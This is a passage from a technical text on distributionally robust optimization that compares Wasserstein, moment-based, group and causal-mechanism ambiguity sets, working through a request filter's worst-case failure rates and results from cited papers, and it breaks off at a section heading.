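The radius and the order have no meaning until the analyst sets the ground cost, and that choice largely determines which shifts the set covers. If the analyst assigns a cost of 1 to every change to a case, large or small, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation and no longer reflects which cases are close to each other.

Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, show how much the choice of ground cost can matter. They consider a small network that carries goods through three intermediate nodes, each of which occasionally fails. A planner must use a limited record of past failures to decide how much capacity to build, and pays 1,000 for each unit that does not arrive. Planning from the raw record takes at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the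 best total cost. Plans made with a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001, whose ground cost is the number of nodes that change state, are much better and vary less from one sample to another. With a flat ground cost of 1 for any change, robust planning is no better than using the raw record at any radius. The flat ground cost is the same whether one node fails or all three do, so the worst-case distribution adds probability only to total failure. Extra capacity makes no difference when every route is down, so the planner learns nothing about where to build it.

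For supervised learning, where each case has an input x and an outcome y, the ground cost also has to say what a change of outcome costs. A common form is

c = (distance between the inputs) + κ × (change in the outcome),

where κ is the label price. For categories, the change in the outcome is 1 if the category differs and 0 if it doesn't.

The label price κ, the distance assigned to changing a request's outcome, determines whether the filter's guarantee covers the phrasing that gets every request with a score of 2 or more past it. This phrasing changes the outcome for 1.3% of requests without changing their scores, so the shift lies at a distance of 0.0128κ from P. A ball of radius 0.02 contains it if κ is at most 1.57. A shift can now make a request fail either by raising its score to 2.326 or by changing its outcome directly, which uses a distance of κ. If κ is above 0.73, changing the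 outcome uses more distance than any of the moves in the original worst case, and the limit stays at 5.5%. For any κ between 0.73 and 1.57, the guarantee therefore covers the new phrasing without a higher limit. At κ = 0.1 the limit rises to 21%, because the same radius allows far more changed outcomes. At κ = infinity, no radius is large enough to cover the phrasing.

Many applications give label changes an infinite transport cost. Sinha and colleagues do this to perturb only the inputs, and they note that an infinite cost can also confine changes to one small region of an image. The ball still contains some conditional shifts, because a case keeps its label when its input changes. A cat photograph altered to look more like a dog keeps the label "cat", so the ball contains distributions in which some dog-like pictures are labelled "cat". But the overall share of each label can't change,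 so the ball never contains a shift that turns every label from 0 to 1.

A finite penalty for changing a label makes sense when the recorded outcomes are unreliable. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) trains models to diagnose machine faults at several sites, where operators do not always label the same fault in the same way. For each example, training uses the largest of the loss under the recorded label and the losses under each alternative label minus κλ, where κ is the penalty. Lowering κ therefore gives more protection against wrong labels and makes training rely less on the recorded ones. In most tests, this method did better than ordinary training with the same privacy protection, especially when the noise added for privacy was strong. The tests covered noisy training, not faults whose symptoms change after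 deployment.

### Links to regularization and adversarial training

Wasserstein sets are closely related to two techniques that machine learning already used. The first is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. If the loss can change by at most L per unit of ground cost, moving the cases by r on average can raise the risk by at most L × r, so training a model to have a small L makes it more robust.

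For linear regression the connection is exact. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, consider a model that predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w. Take the absolute error as the loss, and let inputs and outcomes take any value. With a label price κ, their result for order 1 gives a worst-case risk of

the average error on the data + r × the larger of ‖w‖\* and 1/κ.

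Here ‖w‖\* is the most that the prediction can change when the inputs move by one unit, and it depends on how the analyst measures that movement. For straight-line distance, it is the length of w, so weights of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 5. If the analyst counts only the largest change to any single input, it is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7. That sum is the penalty in the lasso, a popular method that tends to set many weights to zero. An analyst who chooses one of these penalties therefore implicitly chooses a ground cost.

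When κ is infinite, labels cannot change, 1/κ is zero, and the result is ordinary regularized regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this assumption "counterintuitive" because every future outcome must already appear in the training data. A finite κ allows new outcomes but may not change the model. The penalty is r/κ for all weights with ‖w‖\* below 1/κ, so it worsens the certificate without favoring any of these models over another. It is constant because no choice of weights can protect against a change in the outcomes.

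The second technique is adversarial training, in which a developer alters each training example to raise the model's loss and then trains on the altered version. In its standard form each example may move by at most a fixed amount ε. This is the worst case over an order-infinity ball of radius ε, with an infinite label price if the labels stay fixed. For each training example, Sinha and colleagues' penalized version:

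1. starts from the original example and changes it in small steps that raise ℓ(y) − γc(x, y), where γ is a fixed penalty that plays the part of λ in the dual,
2. stops near a maximum,
3. adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss on the changed example.

The maximum in step 2 is ℓ_λ(x) from the dual. Searching for it requires a penalty large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that for neural networks this penalty is hard to calculate and can be so large that the examples hardly move and robust training becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

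With a lower penalty, the search for each example may stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show one way to detect this. If two examples could exchange destinations and reduce the total squared distance, the search has not found the worst case, because the exchange would produce the same altered data with less movement. They prove that the search then falls short of the worst case by at least λ times the excess squared distance. One of their remedies exchanges destinations between examples as the search proceeds. The other trains a second neural network to alter all the examples together, built so that no such exchange could reduce the distance. Both gave more robust models than standard adversarial training on image classification and control tasks, and the second was stronger overall. These methods improve training, but a certificate still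 needs a separate calculation.

### When the distance is the wrong one

The case for bounded movement depends on a ground cost that assigns low values to plausible changes and high values to implausible ones. Such a cost is easy to choose for the filter's difficulty score. For images, sensor readings and text, analysts often use whatever distance the data format supplies, which may have little to do with what people find similar. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel may change almost every pixel value but leave the picture looking the same, while a few altered strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. For a machine with a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor, the ambiguity set depends on whether engineers record pressure in pascals or bars. Text usually enters such calculations as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to it, and two requests that differ only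 by the word "not" may have similar embeddings but need opposite responses. The same difficulty affects Wasserstein methods for training language models on human preferences, which a later section covers.

*Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of straight-line distance, which assumes that cases can move equally easily in every direction. Real changes often follow particular paths, as migrating birds and circulating blood do. With the wrong ground cost, the optimal transport plan takes shortcuts that are impossible in reality.

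Their remedy is to learn the cost from examples of real movement. The method needs pairs of observations that show the same thing before and after a change, such as the positions of a few tagged birds. For each pair it records the displacement, and it combines these into a matrix Σ whose entries are largest along the directions in which things have moved. The new distance between x and y is

√((x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y)),

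where I is the identity matrix, which on its own would give the straight-line distance, and η sets how strongly the examples count. In a direction where Σ has strength s, distances shrink by a factor of √(1 + ηs). In directions where nobody has seen any movement, they stay the same. No further training is needed, because the formula gives the cost directly.

Naumann and colleagues tested whether this cost could recover known movements. They used hourly air-quality readings from an Italian city and energy data from a house, and matched each reading with one taken one to six hours later. They report substantial improvements over straight-line distance, and for migrating birds a small number of well-chosen pairs was enough. These experiments concern past changes and do not test a robust guarantee. Many deployments also have no such pairs, because this year's users are not the ones who sent requests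 last year.

Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, learn the transport cost from the system's performance instead. They study controllers for machines and processes subject to random disturbances. A standard Wasserstein ball allows these disturbances to change equally in all directions, although some directions affect the controller much more than others. Wu, Ning and Shi multiply each displacement by a matrix Λ before measuring its length, so that changes in some directions count as larger than in others. One procedure designs a robust controller for a given Λ. A second simulates that controller from many starting states and adjusts Λ to lower the average running cost, subject to a safety constraint. The past disturbances are worked out from recorded runs of the system and a known linear model of its behaviour.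 In a numerical example and an inventory problem, control with the learned transport cost performed better than standard Wasserstein control.

To keep the statistical guarantee, Wu and colleagues multiply the radius by the largest factor by which Λ stretches any direction. No distance can grow by more than that factor, so the new ball contains everything in the old one, and the guarantee holds even if Λ was fitted to the same data. For the same starting radius, the learned ball can therefore only add distributions, so no controller's worst-case cost can fall. The better performance must come from choosing a different controller or a smaller starting radius, since the proof gives no tighter limit. The guarantee covers only sampling error. Tuning a safety set to improve performance also creates a conflict of interest, which the section on who should choose the set discusses.

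Learning the cost from past movement has a different limitation, since it can loosen the guarantee when past changes affected whether the filter fails. Suppose the filter's requests have a length as well as a difficulty score, and that past changes affected only length. A learned cost might divide the cost of changing length by ten. If length has no effect on whether the filter fails, an order-1 ball of radius 0.02 then covers a general shift in length of 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the limit stays at 5.5%. If past changes had affected difficulty instead, the same reduction in cost would raise the limit to 21%. The owner could shrink the radius to lower the limit, but the ball would then cover less movement in every direction absent from the past examples.

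## The case for known averages: moment sets

A ball of distributions needs a nominal distribution at its centre, and sometimes nobody has one. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that uses noisy summary statistics from a credit bureau but can't see the records behind them. Scarf's inventory buyer was in a similar position. For such cases, a third view is that a guarantee should assume only the averages that somebody has measured well, and should hold for every distribution with those averages.

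Averages also take relatively little data to estimate. In ten dimensions, a mean and a covariance matrix contain 65 distinct numbers. Unless the data have very heavy tails, halving the error in each number takes four times as much data, whereas halving the standard Wasserstein radius takes 1,024 times as much.

### Fixing the mean and variance

A moment is the average of some function of the data. The mean is the average of z, and the second moment is the average of z². A moment set has the form

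U = {Q : E_Q[g(z)] is in F},

where g lists the functions to average and F contains the values that the analyst allows. In an exact moment set, F contains a single value for each average. In a tolerance-based set, it contains a range.

The simplest useful moment set fixes only the mean of a quantity that can't be negative. If requests take 2 seconds on average, at most 20% of them can take 10 seconds or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 2. This is Markov's inequality. Scarf's set fixes the variance as well.

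Suppose the filter's owner knows that the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and assumes nothing else about their distribution. The filter fails when a score reaches t = 2.326. The highest possible failure rate can be derived in three steps.

1. Take the curve q(z) = (tz + 1)²/(1 + t²)². It is a square, so it never falls below 0. It equals 1 at z = t and keeps rising beyond that point, so it is at least 1 wherever the filter fails.
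2. The curve therefore lies on or above the filter's loss everywhere, and the failure rate under any Q is at most the average of q under Q.
3. That average is (t² × E[z²] + 2t × E[z] + 1)/(1 + t²)². With E[z] = 0 and E[z²] = 1, it equals 1/(1 + t²).

The limit is 1/(1 + 2.326²), or 15.6%. This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. A distribution can reach the limit only if it puts all its probability where the curve touches the loss, at t and −1/t. The worst distribution therefore gives 15.6% of requests a score of 2.326 and the other 84.4% a score of −0.43. Its mean is 0.156 × 2.326 − 0.844 × 0.43 = 0 and its variance is 1, so it belongs to the set, and no argument from these two averages alone can give a lower limit.

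The formula barely changes for data with many variables, and it does not include the number of variables. Kuhn and colleagues prove Marshall and Olkin's result that the highest probability of failure is 1/(1 + Δ²) when the failure region is closed and convex (convex means that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points). Here Δ is the distance from the mean to the nearest failing case, after rescaling the data to make the covariance matrix the identity.

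The limit falls slowly as failures move further from the mean. A filter that failed only at scores of 5 or more would fail on about 3 requests in 10 million under the normal curve, but its limit would be 3.8%. For a limit of 1%, the failures would have to lie almost ten standard deviations from the mean. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation*, found the same weakness when they used a moment set to estimate how probable an unseen observation might be. They liked that the set has no radius to tune, but found that two moments often describe the tails too poorly.

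### Any shape, but only one mean

An exact moment set covers some shifts with infinite KL divergence. The scores may split into two clusters, grow a long tail or take values that never occurred in testing, as long as the mean and variance stay the same. But if every request becomes 0.01 points harder, the new distribution is outside the set.

The guarantee then no longer applies, whether or not the filter's failure rate exceeds the 15.6% limit. If the whole normal curve moves 0.2 points to the right, the filter fails on only 1.7% of requests. Other distributions with mean 0.2 and variance 1 exceed the limit, and the worst reaches 18.1%. A deployment distribution would match the old mean and variance exactly only by coincidence, so the exact set covers almost no real shifts, even though it contains an enormous variety of distributions.

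Fixed averages also restrict only the quantities being averaged. The limit of 15.6% assumes that the weak spot stays at 2.326. If the new phrasing lowers it to 2, the same mean and variance allow a failure rate of 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%. If an analyst fixes the averages of the scores but lets the outcomes vary freely, the limit rises to 100%, because the set then includes cases where every request fails.

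### Adding tolerances

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for errors in the moments themselves. Starting from an estimated mean m and covariance matrix S, they admit every distribution that meets two conditions:

- (E[z] − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E[z] − m) ≤ γ₁
- E[(z − m)(z − m)ᵀ] ≤ γ₂S.

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The second sets only an upper limit on the spread around the old mean in every direction. With a single variable, the mean may move by up to √γ₁ standard deviations, and the average squared distance from the old mean may be at most γ₂ times the old variance.

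For the filter, γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 1.04 make the set just large enough to include the normal curve moved 0.2 points to the right, a shift that the exact set leaves out. The limit rises from 15.6% to 18.1%. This increase is modest mainly because the exact set's limit was already so high.

Delage and Ye show how to choose the two tolerances so that the set contains the distribution that generated the data with any desired confidence. Like the radius of a Wasserstein ball, tolerances chosen this way allow for sampling error but not for deployment shift. In a portfolio problem using daily asset returns, their method produced better investment policies than the alternatives.

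One number can replace the two tolerances. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* uses the Gelbrich distance, which compares two pairs of mean and covariance matrix. With a single variable it is

√((change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)²).

A Gelbrich set contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within Gelbrich distance r of the estimates. The Gelbrich distance between two distributions is never larger than their order-2 Wasserstein distance, and the two are equal when both distributions are normal. A Gelbrich set therefore contains the order-2 Wasserstein ball of the same radius, along with every other distribution that has similar moments. The filter's limit for the Gelbrich set is 16.2% at radius 0.02 and 21.7% at radius 0.2, compared with 2.1% and 9.3% for the Wasserstein ball.

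Gelbrich sets suit problems in which the loss is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as the loss on a portfolio of shares. If the mean and covariance are exact, the average over the worst 10% of losses can't exceed the mean loss plus three standard deviations. For a normal distribution, that average is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. A radius of r raises the bound by 3.16 × r × the length of the weight vector. As in Wasserstein regression, the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with a penalty on large weights.

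### A strange state of knowledge

Gao and Kleywegt object that moment sets rest on the "curious assumption" that the analyst knows certain averages exactly and nothing else about the distribution. Usually an analyst has either repeated observations, which reveal much more than two averages, or no observations, and so doesn't know the averages either. The filter's worst distribution shows how much information the set leaves out, since it has only two score values and a list of past scores would show more.

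A defender of moment sets can answer that past scores don't determine the shape of future scores, but they don't determine the future mean and variance either. Fixing the averages but not the shape makes sense when something keeps the averages stable while the shape varies, or when the owner keeps measuring the averages in use. It also suits the lender, who receives averages without records. For a developer with a large test set and no particular reason to expect stable averages, the objection seems right.

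Gao and Kleywegt add that implausible worst cases lead to poor decisions. They cite work by Wang and colleagues on Scarf's own inventory problem, where the order that is best against a two-point distribution does badly in likelier scenarios. How badly depends on the case. Suppose a shop buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10, unsold stock is worthless, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Scarf showed that the average unmet demand is at most

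½ × (√(a² + 20²) − a),

where a is the order minus 100. The order with the best worst case is 115, which guarantees an expected profit of 720. The matching worst distribution is as odd as the filter's, with demand of 90 four times out of five and 140 otherwise. But if demand is in fact normal, an order of 115 earns 743.8 on average, and the best possible order, 117, earns 744.0.

An absurd worst case can still lead to a sensible choice, because the choice depends only on how the options compare. But it directly affects a certificate, because its number is the failure rate in that worst case, and the filter's owner has to decide whether 15.6% is acceptable.

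### Conditions on the shape

The usual remedy is to exclude the strangest distributions. In *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020) attribute the criticism of Chebyshev's inequality partly to distributions that rely on an unlimited range of values, and they add a lowest and highest possible value. Restricting the filter's scores to between −4 and 4 doesn't lower the 15.6% limit, because the two-point distribution still qualifies.

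Roos and colleagues also replace the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, because outliers distort it less. Among 1,000 scores, one mistyped as 30 adds about 0.9 to the variance but only 0.03 to the mean absolute deviation. For the filter, the new limit is the mean absolute deviation divided by twice the threshold, or 0.80/(2 × 2.326) = 17.2%. In the worst distributions, the failing requests still all score exactly 2.326, but the successful ones can now spread out below the mean.

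A condition on the distribution's shape helps much more. A distribution is unimodal if it has a single peak and falls away on both sides. In *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming*, Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn (2016) attribute the excessive caution of Chebyshev-type limits to the isolated points in the worst distribution, and requiring a single peak rules out most such points. Gauss showed in 1823 that, in one dimension, this requirement cuts the limit on large deviations in either direction to 4/9 of Chebyshev's. The same factor applies to the filter's one-sided limit, which falls from 15.6% to 6.9%.

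| What the owner assumes about the scores | Filter's worst failure rate |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, mean absolute deviation 0.80 | 17.2% |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 15.6% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, all scores between −4 and 4 | 15.6% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, symmetric | 9.2% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, one peak | 6.9% |
| Mean 0, variance 1, symmetric with one peak | 4.1% |
| Normal curve | 1% |

The worst single-peaked distribution is still peculiar. It gives 79% of requests a score of exactly −0.43 and spreads the rest evenly between −0.43 and 3.70, so a third of that remainder fails. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) shows that the extreme cases for single-peaked distributions are generally mixtures like this one, made of at most three uniform distributions, one of which often shrinks to a point.

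More seriously, the condition may exclude the shift that the owner fears. If a group of attackers starts sending hard requests, their scores may form a second peak around 3. The 6.9% limit would then no longer apply, though the 15.6% limit still would if the overall mean and variance happened to stay the same. Past data can show that the scores had one peak, but the owner needs some other reason to think that they will always have one.

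### What computers can solve

Moment sets have always appealed partly for computational reasons. Delage and Ye proved that their robust problem can be solved efficiently for a wide range of loss functions, and Van Parys and colleagues proved that the single-peak limit stays tractable in many dimensions. In 2014 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Melvyn Sim brought many such sets into one framework by adding an extra variable. For example, to limit the mean absolute deviation of the scores to 0.80, the analyst gives each case a second number u that is at least |z| and requires u to average 0.80. The limit on spread then becomes a condition on the mean of the pair (z, u), which methods for sets that fix only a mean can handle.

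Their framework also lets the analyst state how much probability lies in certain regions, for example that at least 90% of scores are between −2 and 2. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with General Uncertainty Structure* (2026) describes when the resulting problem can be solved exactly and efficiently. Any two regions must either be separate or have one strictly inside the other, and the cost must be the largest of a finite number of linear functions, as it is in the inventory problem. Outside these conditions, exact solutions remain very hard to find. Averages of higher powers, such as z³ and z⁴, would describe the tails better, but Kuhn and colleagues note that they generally make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The mean and covariance are therefore easier to use, even where other averages would be more informative about failures.

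Moments can also supplement other evidence. Şen and colleagues build one ambiguity set for each source of information and guard only against distributions in all of them. The lender could combine a ball around its own loan records with a moment set from the credit bureau's statistics. The worst-case risk over this intersection is never higher than over either set alone, but the guarantee now holds only if the deployment distribution is in both sets. Even deciding whether the sets have any distribution in common can be NP-hard, so Şen and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the worst-case risk, which keeps the guarantee valid. In their experiment with noisy moments and histograms, a classifier trained this way fell short of the best achievable performance by roughly half as much as one trained on a single set.

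## The case for naming what may change: groups and mechanisms

A ball limits the size of a shift but not its cause. The people who run a system often know what will change but not how far the new distribution will be from the old one, by any distance measure. They may know, for example, that the company is about to launch in Wales or that a hospital plans to order more blood tests. A fourth view is that the ambiguity set should be based on this knowledge. A structured set lists the groups whose shares may change, or the steps of the data-generating process that may change, and holds everything else fixed.

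*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that built a model in September 2013 to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. That outcome takes a year to observe, so the training data covered only customers who first bought between January and September 2012. The company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October 2012. On customers who arrived after the launch, a neural network's score on a standard ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. When the retailer built the model, it had no outcomes for these customers, but it had known about the promotion for eleven months.

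### Mixtures of named groups

Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest structured approach. The analyst divides the cases into m groups, where P_g is the distribution within group g, and admits every mixture of them:

U = {β₁P₁ + … + β_mP_m : every β_g is at least 0, and they add up to 1}.

The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst-case risk is therefore the risk in the worst group.

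Suppose 95% of the filter's requests are in English and 0.8% of those fail, while the other 5% are in Welsh and 4.8% of those fail. The overall failure rate is 1%. Group DRO gives an upper limit of 4.8% for any future mix of the two languages. An all-Welsh deployment makes every Welsh request 20 times as common, which is a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0. A KL ball of that radius gives a limit of 77%, and a cap of 20 on the density ratio gives 20%. Both sets contain the all-Welsh distribution, but also many others in which failing requests become more common regardless of language. The group set has a lower limit because it excludes those distributions. It also excludes any change within a language, so the guarantee no longer holds if Welsh requests become slightly harder.

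Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) use the standard training procedure for such sets in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. The algorithm draws an example from a randomly chosen group and multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the product of the loss and a step size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence as training goes on.

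Waterbirds, a common test for these methods, shows water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Most water birds in the training data appear on water, so an ordinary classifier relies on the background. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 62.6% in the worst of the four bird-and-background groups. Group DRO reached 90.6% in the worst group and averaged 92.7%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with very few blond men, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 47.7% to 89.3%. Weighting whole groups avoids the collapse that Hu and colleagues found.

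### Changing one step of the process

Named groups suit a change in who or what arrives. Other changes affect a decision made along the way, as when doctors at a second hospital order a test less often for the same kinds of patient. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, build a set for this case. They sort the variables into three kinds and write the distribution as a product:

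P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z).

The variables in Z keep their distribution. Those in W may depend on Z in a new way, and those in V depend on W and Z as before. For test orders, Z is the patient information that doctors use, W is whether they order the test, and V includes the result.

To limit the change, Subbaswamy and colleagues choose a share α and look for the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss, subject to the condition that Z has the same distribution in it as in the whole population. This amounts to the earlier cap of 1/α on the density ratio, applied separately at each value of Z. The dual is the CVaR formula with a threshold η(Z) for each value of Z instead of a single number:

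the minimum over η of E_P[η(Z) + (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊/α].

Here μ(W, Z) is the average loss among cases with the same W and Z. Because of this averaging, the worst case can't consist only of the failures among patients with the same W and Z, so the result need not equal the ordinary error rate divided by α. Both μ and η are unknown functions, and plugging in machine-learning estimates of them can badly bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore add a correction that lets the estimation error shrink as n^(−1/2) under suitable conditions.

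When the method was applied to a real diagnostic model with α set at 60%, the worst shift in all the inputs together substantially changed the mix of patients' ages. The worst shift in test ordering left that mix as it was, which is what someone asking about new ordering habits would want. The method can only change how often recorded events occur. Data from an emergency department, for instance, can't be used to test how a model will do in intensive care, where patients experience events that the data don't include.

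### A hospital that orders more tests

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a plausible α. In their simulated hospital, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The test result averages 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A model predicts disease from the result and from whether a doctor ordered the test, which is itself a sign of disease.

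Let Z be whether the patient is sick and W whether the doctor orders the test, and set α at 20%. More than a fifth of the healthy patients had the test, so a subpopulation can contain a fifth of the healthy patients and include only those who were tested. Similarly, all the sick patients in it can be untested. The worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that this is the worst case for any α below 27%.

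A parametric robustness set describes the change by a few numbers, with limits on each. Suppose the change is in how often a hospital tests its patients. If p is the testing rate, its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick patients. Adding the same number δ to both describes a hospital that orders more tests for everyone, or fewer if δ is negative. Using two numbers, one for each group, lets the rates change separately. The set contains the distributions for all values of δ within the stated limits.

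The model labels untested patients healthy, and tested patients sick if their result is above −1. It therefore misclassifies every untested sick patient, 7% of tested sick patients and 69% of tested healthy patients.

| What may change | Healthy patients tested in the worst case | Sick patients tested in the worst case | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 73% | 25% |
| Both log-odds together, by up to 2 | 5% | 27% | 39% |
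| Each log-odds separately, by up to 2 | 73% | 27% | 63% |
| Worst 20% conditional subpopulation | 100% | 0% | 85% |

In this simulation, a model that ignored testing would have no other information to use and would be wrong half the time at any hospital. If testing rises or falls equally for everyone, by up to 2 on the log-odds scale, the original model is safer, with an error rate of at most 39%. Under either of the last two sets, the model that ignores testing has the lower worst-case error rate. The choice of set can therefore determine whether a developer should use a piece of information.

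The method works for any variable with a finite number of categories and for many continuous variables, including normally distributed ones. The new distributions have the same support as P, so the set includes no cases that are impossible under P. When δ contains many numbers, the worst combination is hard to find because the loss may have several peaks. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around δ = 0, which existing algorithms can maximize quickly. For a uniform change, the first-order term measures whether the loss tends to be higher when W is higher among cases with the same Z.

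They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial photographs of faces, with 31 numbers controlling features such as baldness and lipstick. The method took about a hundredth of a second to find shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search using reweighted data took about two seconds and found a less damaging shift in 96 of 100 runs. The quadratic is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can underestimate the loss, so it doesn't give a certificate on its own.

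### Measuring the part that is visible

After launch, a system's owner can usually see the inputs well before the outcomes. The retailer could observe its new customers at once but had to wait a year to learn who had left. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore measure the covariate shift and use an ambiguity set only for the conditional shift.

Ai and Ren work with prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Conformal prediction, the standard method, sets the interval's width from a model's errors on held-out calibration data. A 90% interval is made wide enough to cover about 90% of those errors. Ai and Ren change this method in three steps.

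1. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Its odds for an input x give the ratio Q(x)/P(x), up to a constant.
2. They weight each calibration error by this ratio, so that the errors reflect the new mix of inputs.
3. They assume that the outcome's distribution at each x lies in an f-divergence ball of radius ρ, and raise the 90% target to a level β that still leaves 90% coverage in the worst case.

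For KL, β is the value above 0.9 at which

0.9 × log(0.9/β) + 0.1 × log(0.1/(1 − β)) = ρ.

With ρ = 0.01, the target rises to 93.7%.

A single ball around both inputs and outcomes needs a much larger radius, because the KL divergences of the two parts add. In Ai and Ren's simulation with the largest shift, the inputs contribute 0.64, so the joint radius is 0.65 and the target rises to 99.99%. With a thousand calibration errors, no interval of finite width can meet that target. In the simulations, the joint method often returned intervals of infinite length, while the separate treatment came very close to 90% coverage when ρ matched the true conditional shift. Standard conformal prediction and a version that corrected only for the input shift both fell short of 90%.

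The pattern was the same for a model trained on census data from New York and used to predict incomes in South Dakota, with a target of 80%. The two methods that did not allow for conditional shift missed the target, and the joint ball was far too cautious. The separate treatment stayed near the target over a wide range of ρ.

However, the method needs inputs from the deployment, so nobody can issue the guarantee before launch, and another change in the inputs requires a new calculation. Errors in the estimated ratio reduce the guaranteed coverage, which is a particular problem with many input variables. The set still excludes inputs that P never produced. Without outcomes from deployment, nobody can tell from the data whether ρ is large enough.

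### Movement within the groups

Group DRO assumes that the data describe each group correctly, which is doubtful for small groups. A test of 1,000 requests would include about 50 in Welsh. If none of the 50 failed, the true failure rate in Welsh could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The group itself may also change after launch.

Jo and colleagues deal with both problems by combining two kinds of set. Their hierarchical set allows any mixture of the groups, and within each group it allows every case to move by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group, so cases in smaller groups can move further. They measure distance between a neural network's internal representations of two pictures instead of between their pixels, and they don't allow labels to change.

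To test this, they altered the smallest group in three standard datasets. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all of them in the test data did. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst group fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, while the hierarchical method reached 72.1%. Its advantage was smaller when the altered group consisted of digits rotated 90 degrees (71.8% against 65.9%) or different species of water bird (93.7% against 91.7%).

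The glasses result shows how much a group guarantee depends on its groups staying the same. But 72.1% is well below the 90.4% that the hierarchical method achieved on the original data. The internal representation comes from the network being trained, so a given ε corresponds to different changes in the photographs as training proceeds. The algorithm takes only one step towards a more damaging representation for each example, so it doesn't provide a certificate.

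### Stating a direction

Sometimes people know in which direction a mechanism will change. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) study how to transfer a causal finding between populations, such as the effect of a therapy from a city to a rural region. They assume a known causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, and a linear model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. They specify which weights may change, and their ambiguity set allows each of those weights to change by between δ − b and δ + b. The set is symmetric when δ = 0 and directional when δ is chosen from prior knowledge. It can also allow the noise to change.

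In one simulation, a weight rose by 0.5. The symmetric set, with b = 0.2, allowed only changes between −0.2 and 0.2, so it didn't contain the real shift, and one of the two quantities of interest was 1.80, above the certified limit of 1.72. The directional set, centred on 0.5, gave an interval that contained the true value. The symmetric set needed a b of at least 0.5 to do the same, which made its interval wider.

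Felekis and colleagues also use these sets to learn a correction that adjusts the original model towards the new population. In a six-variable model of lung cancer, the directional set reduced the error by up to 60% compared with no correction, as long as the real shifts stayed close to the expected one. In the same version of the experiment, the correction learned with a symmetric set never gave a significant improvement. If a weight is as likely to fall as to rise, leaving it unchanged is often the safest choice. The two results aren't directly comparable, because each correction was tested on new populations drawn from its own set. Symmetric sets helped against large shifts in some other experiments, by at most 17%.

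The directional set had a large advantage in these tests because its direction was right. When Felekis and colleagues kept the real shift fixed and varied δ, the correction helped only if the set contained the real shift, and otherwise it was worse than no correction. The certified intervals tolerated errors in δ better because they widen as δ moves away from zero in either direction. A large mistake about the direction therefore gave a wide interval that still contained the truth. Felekis and colleagues consider a small δ with the wrong sign riskier.

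### When the list is wrong

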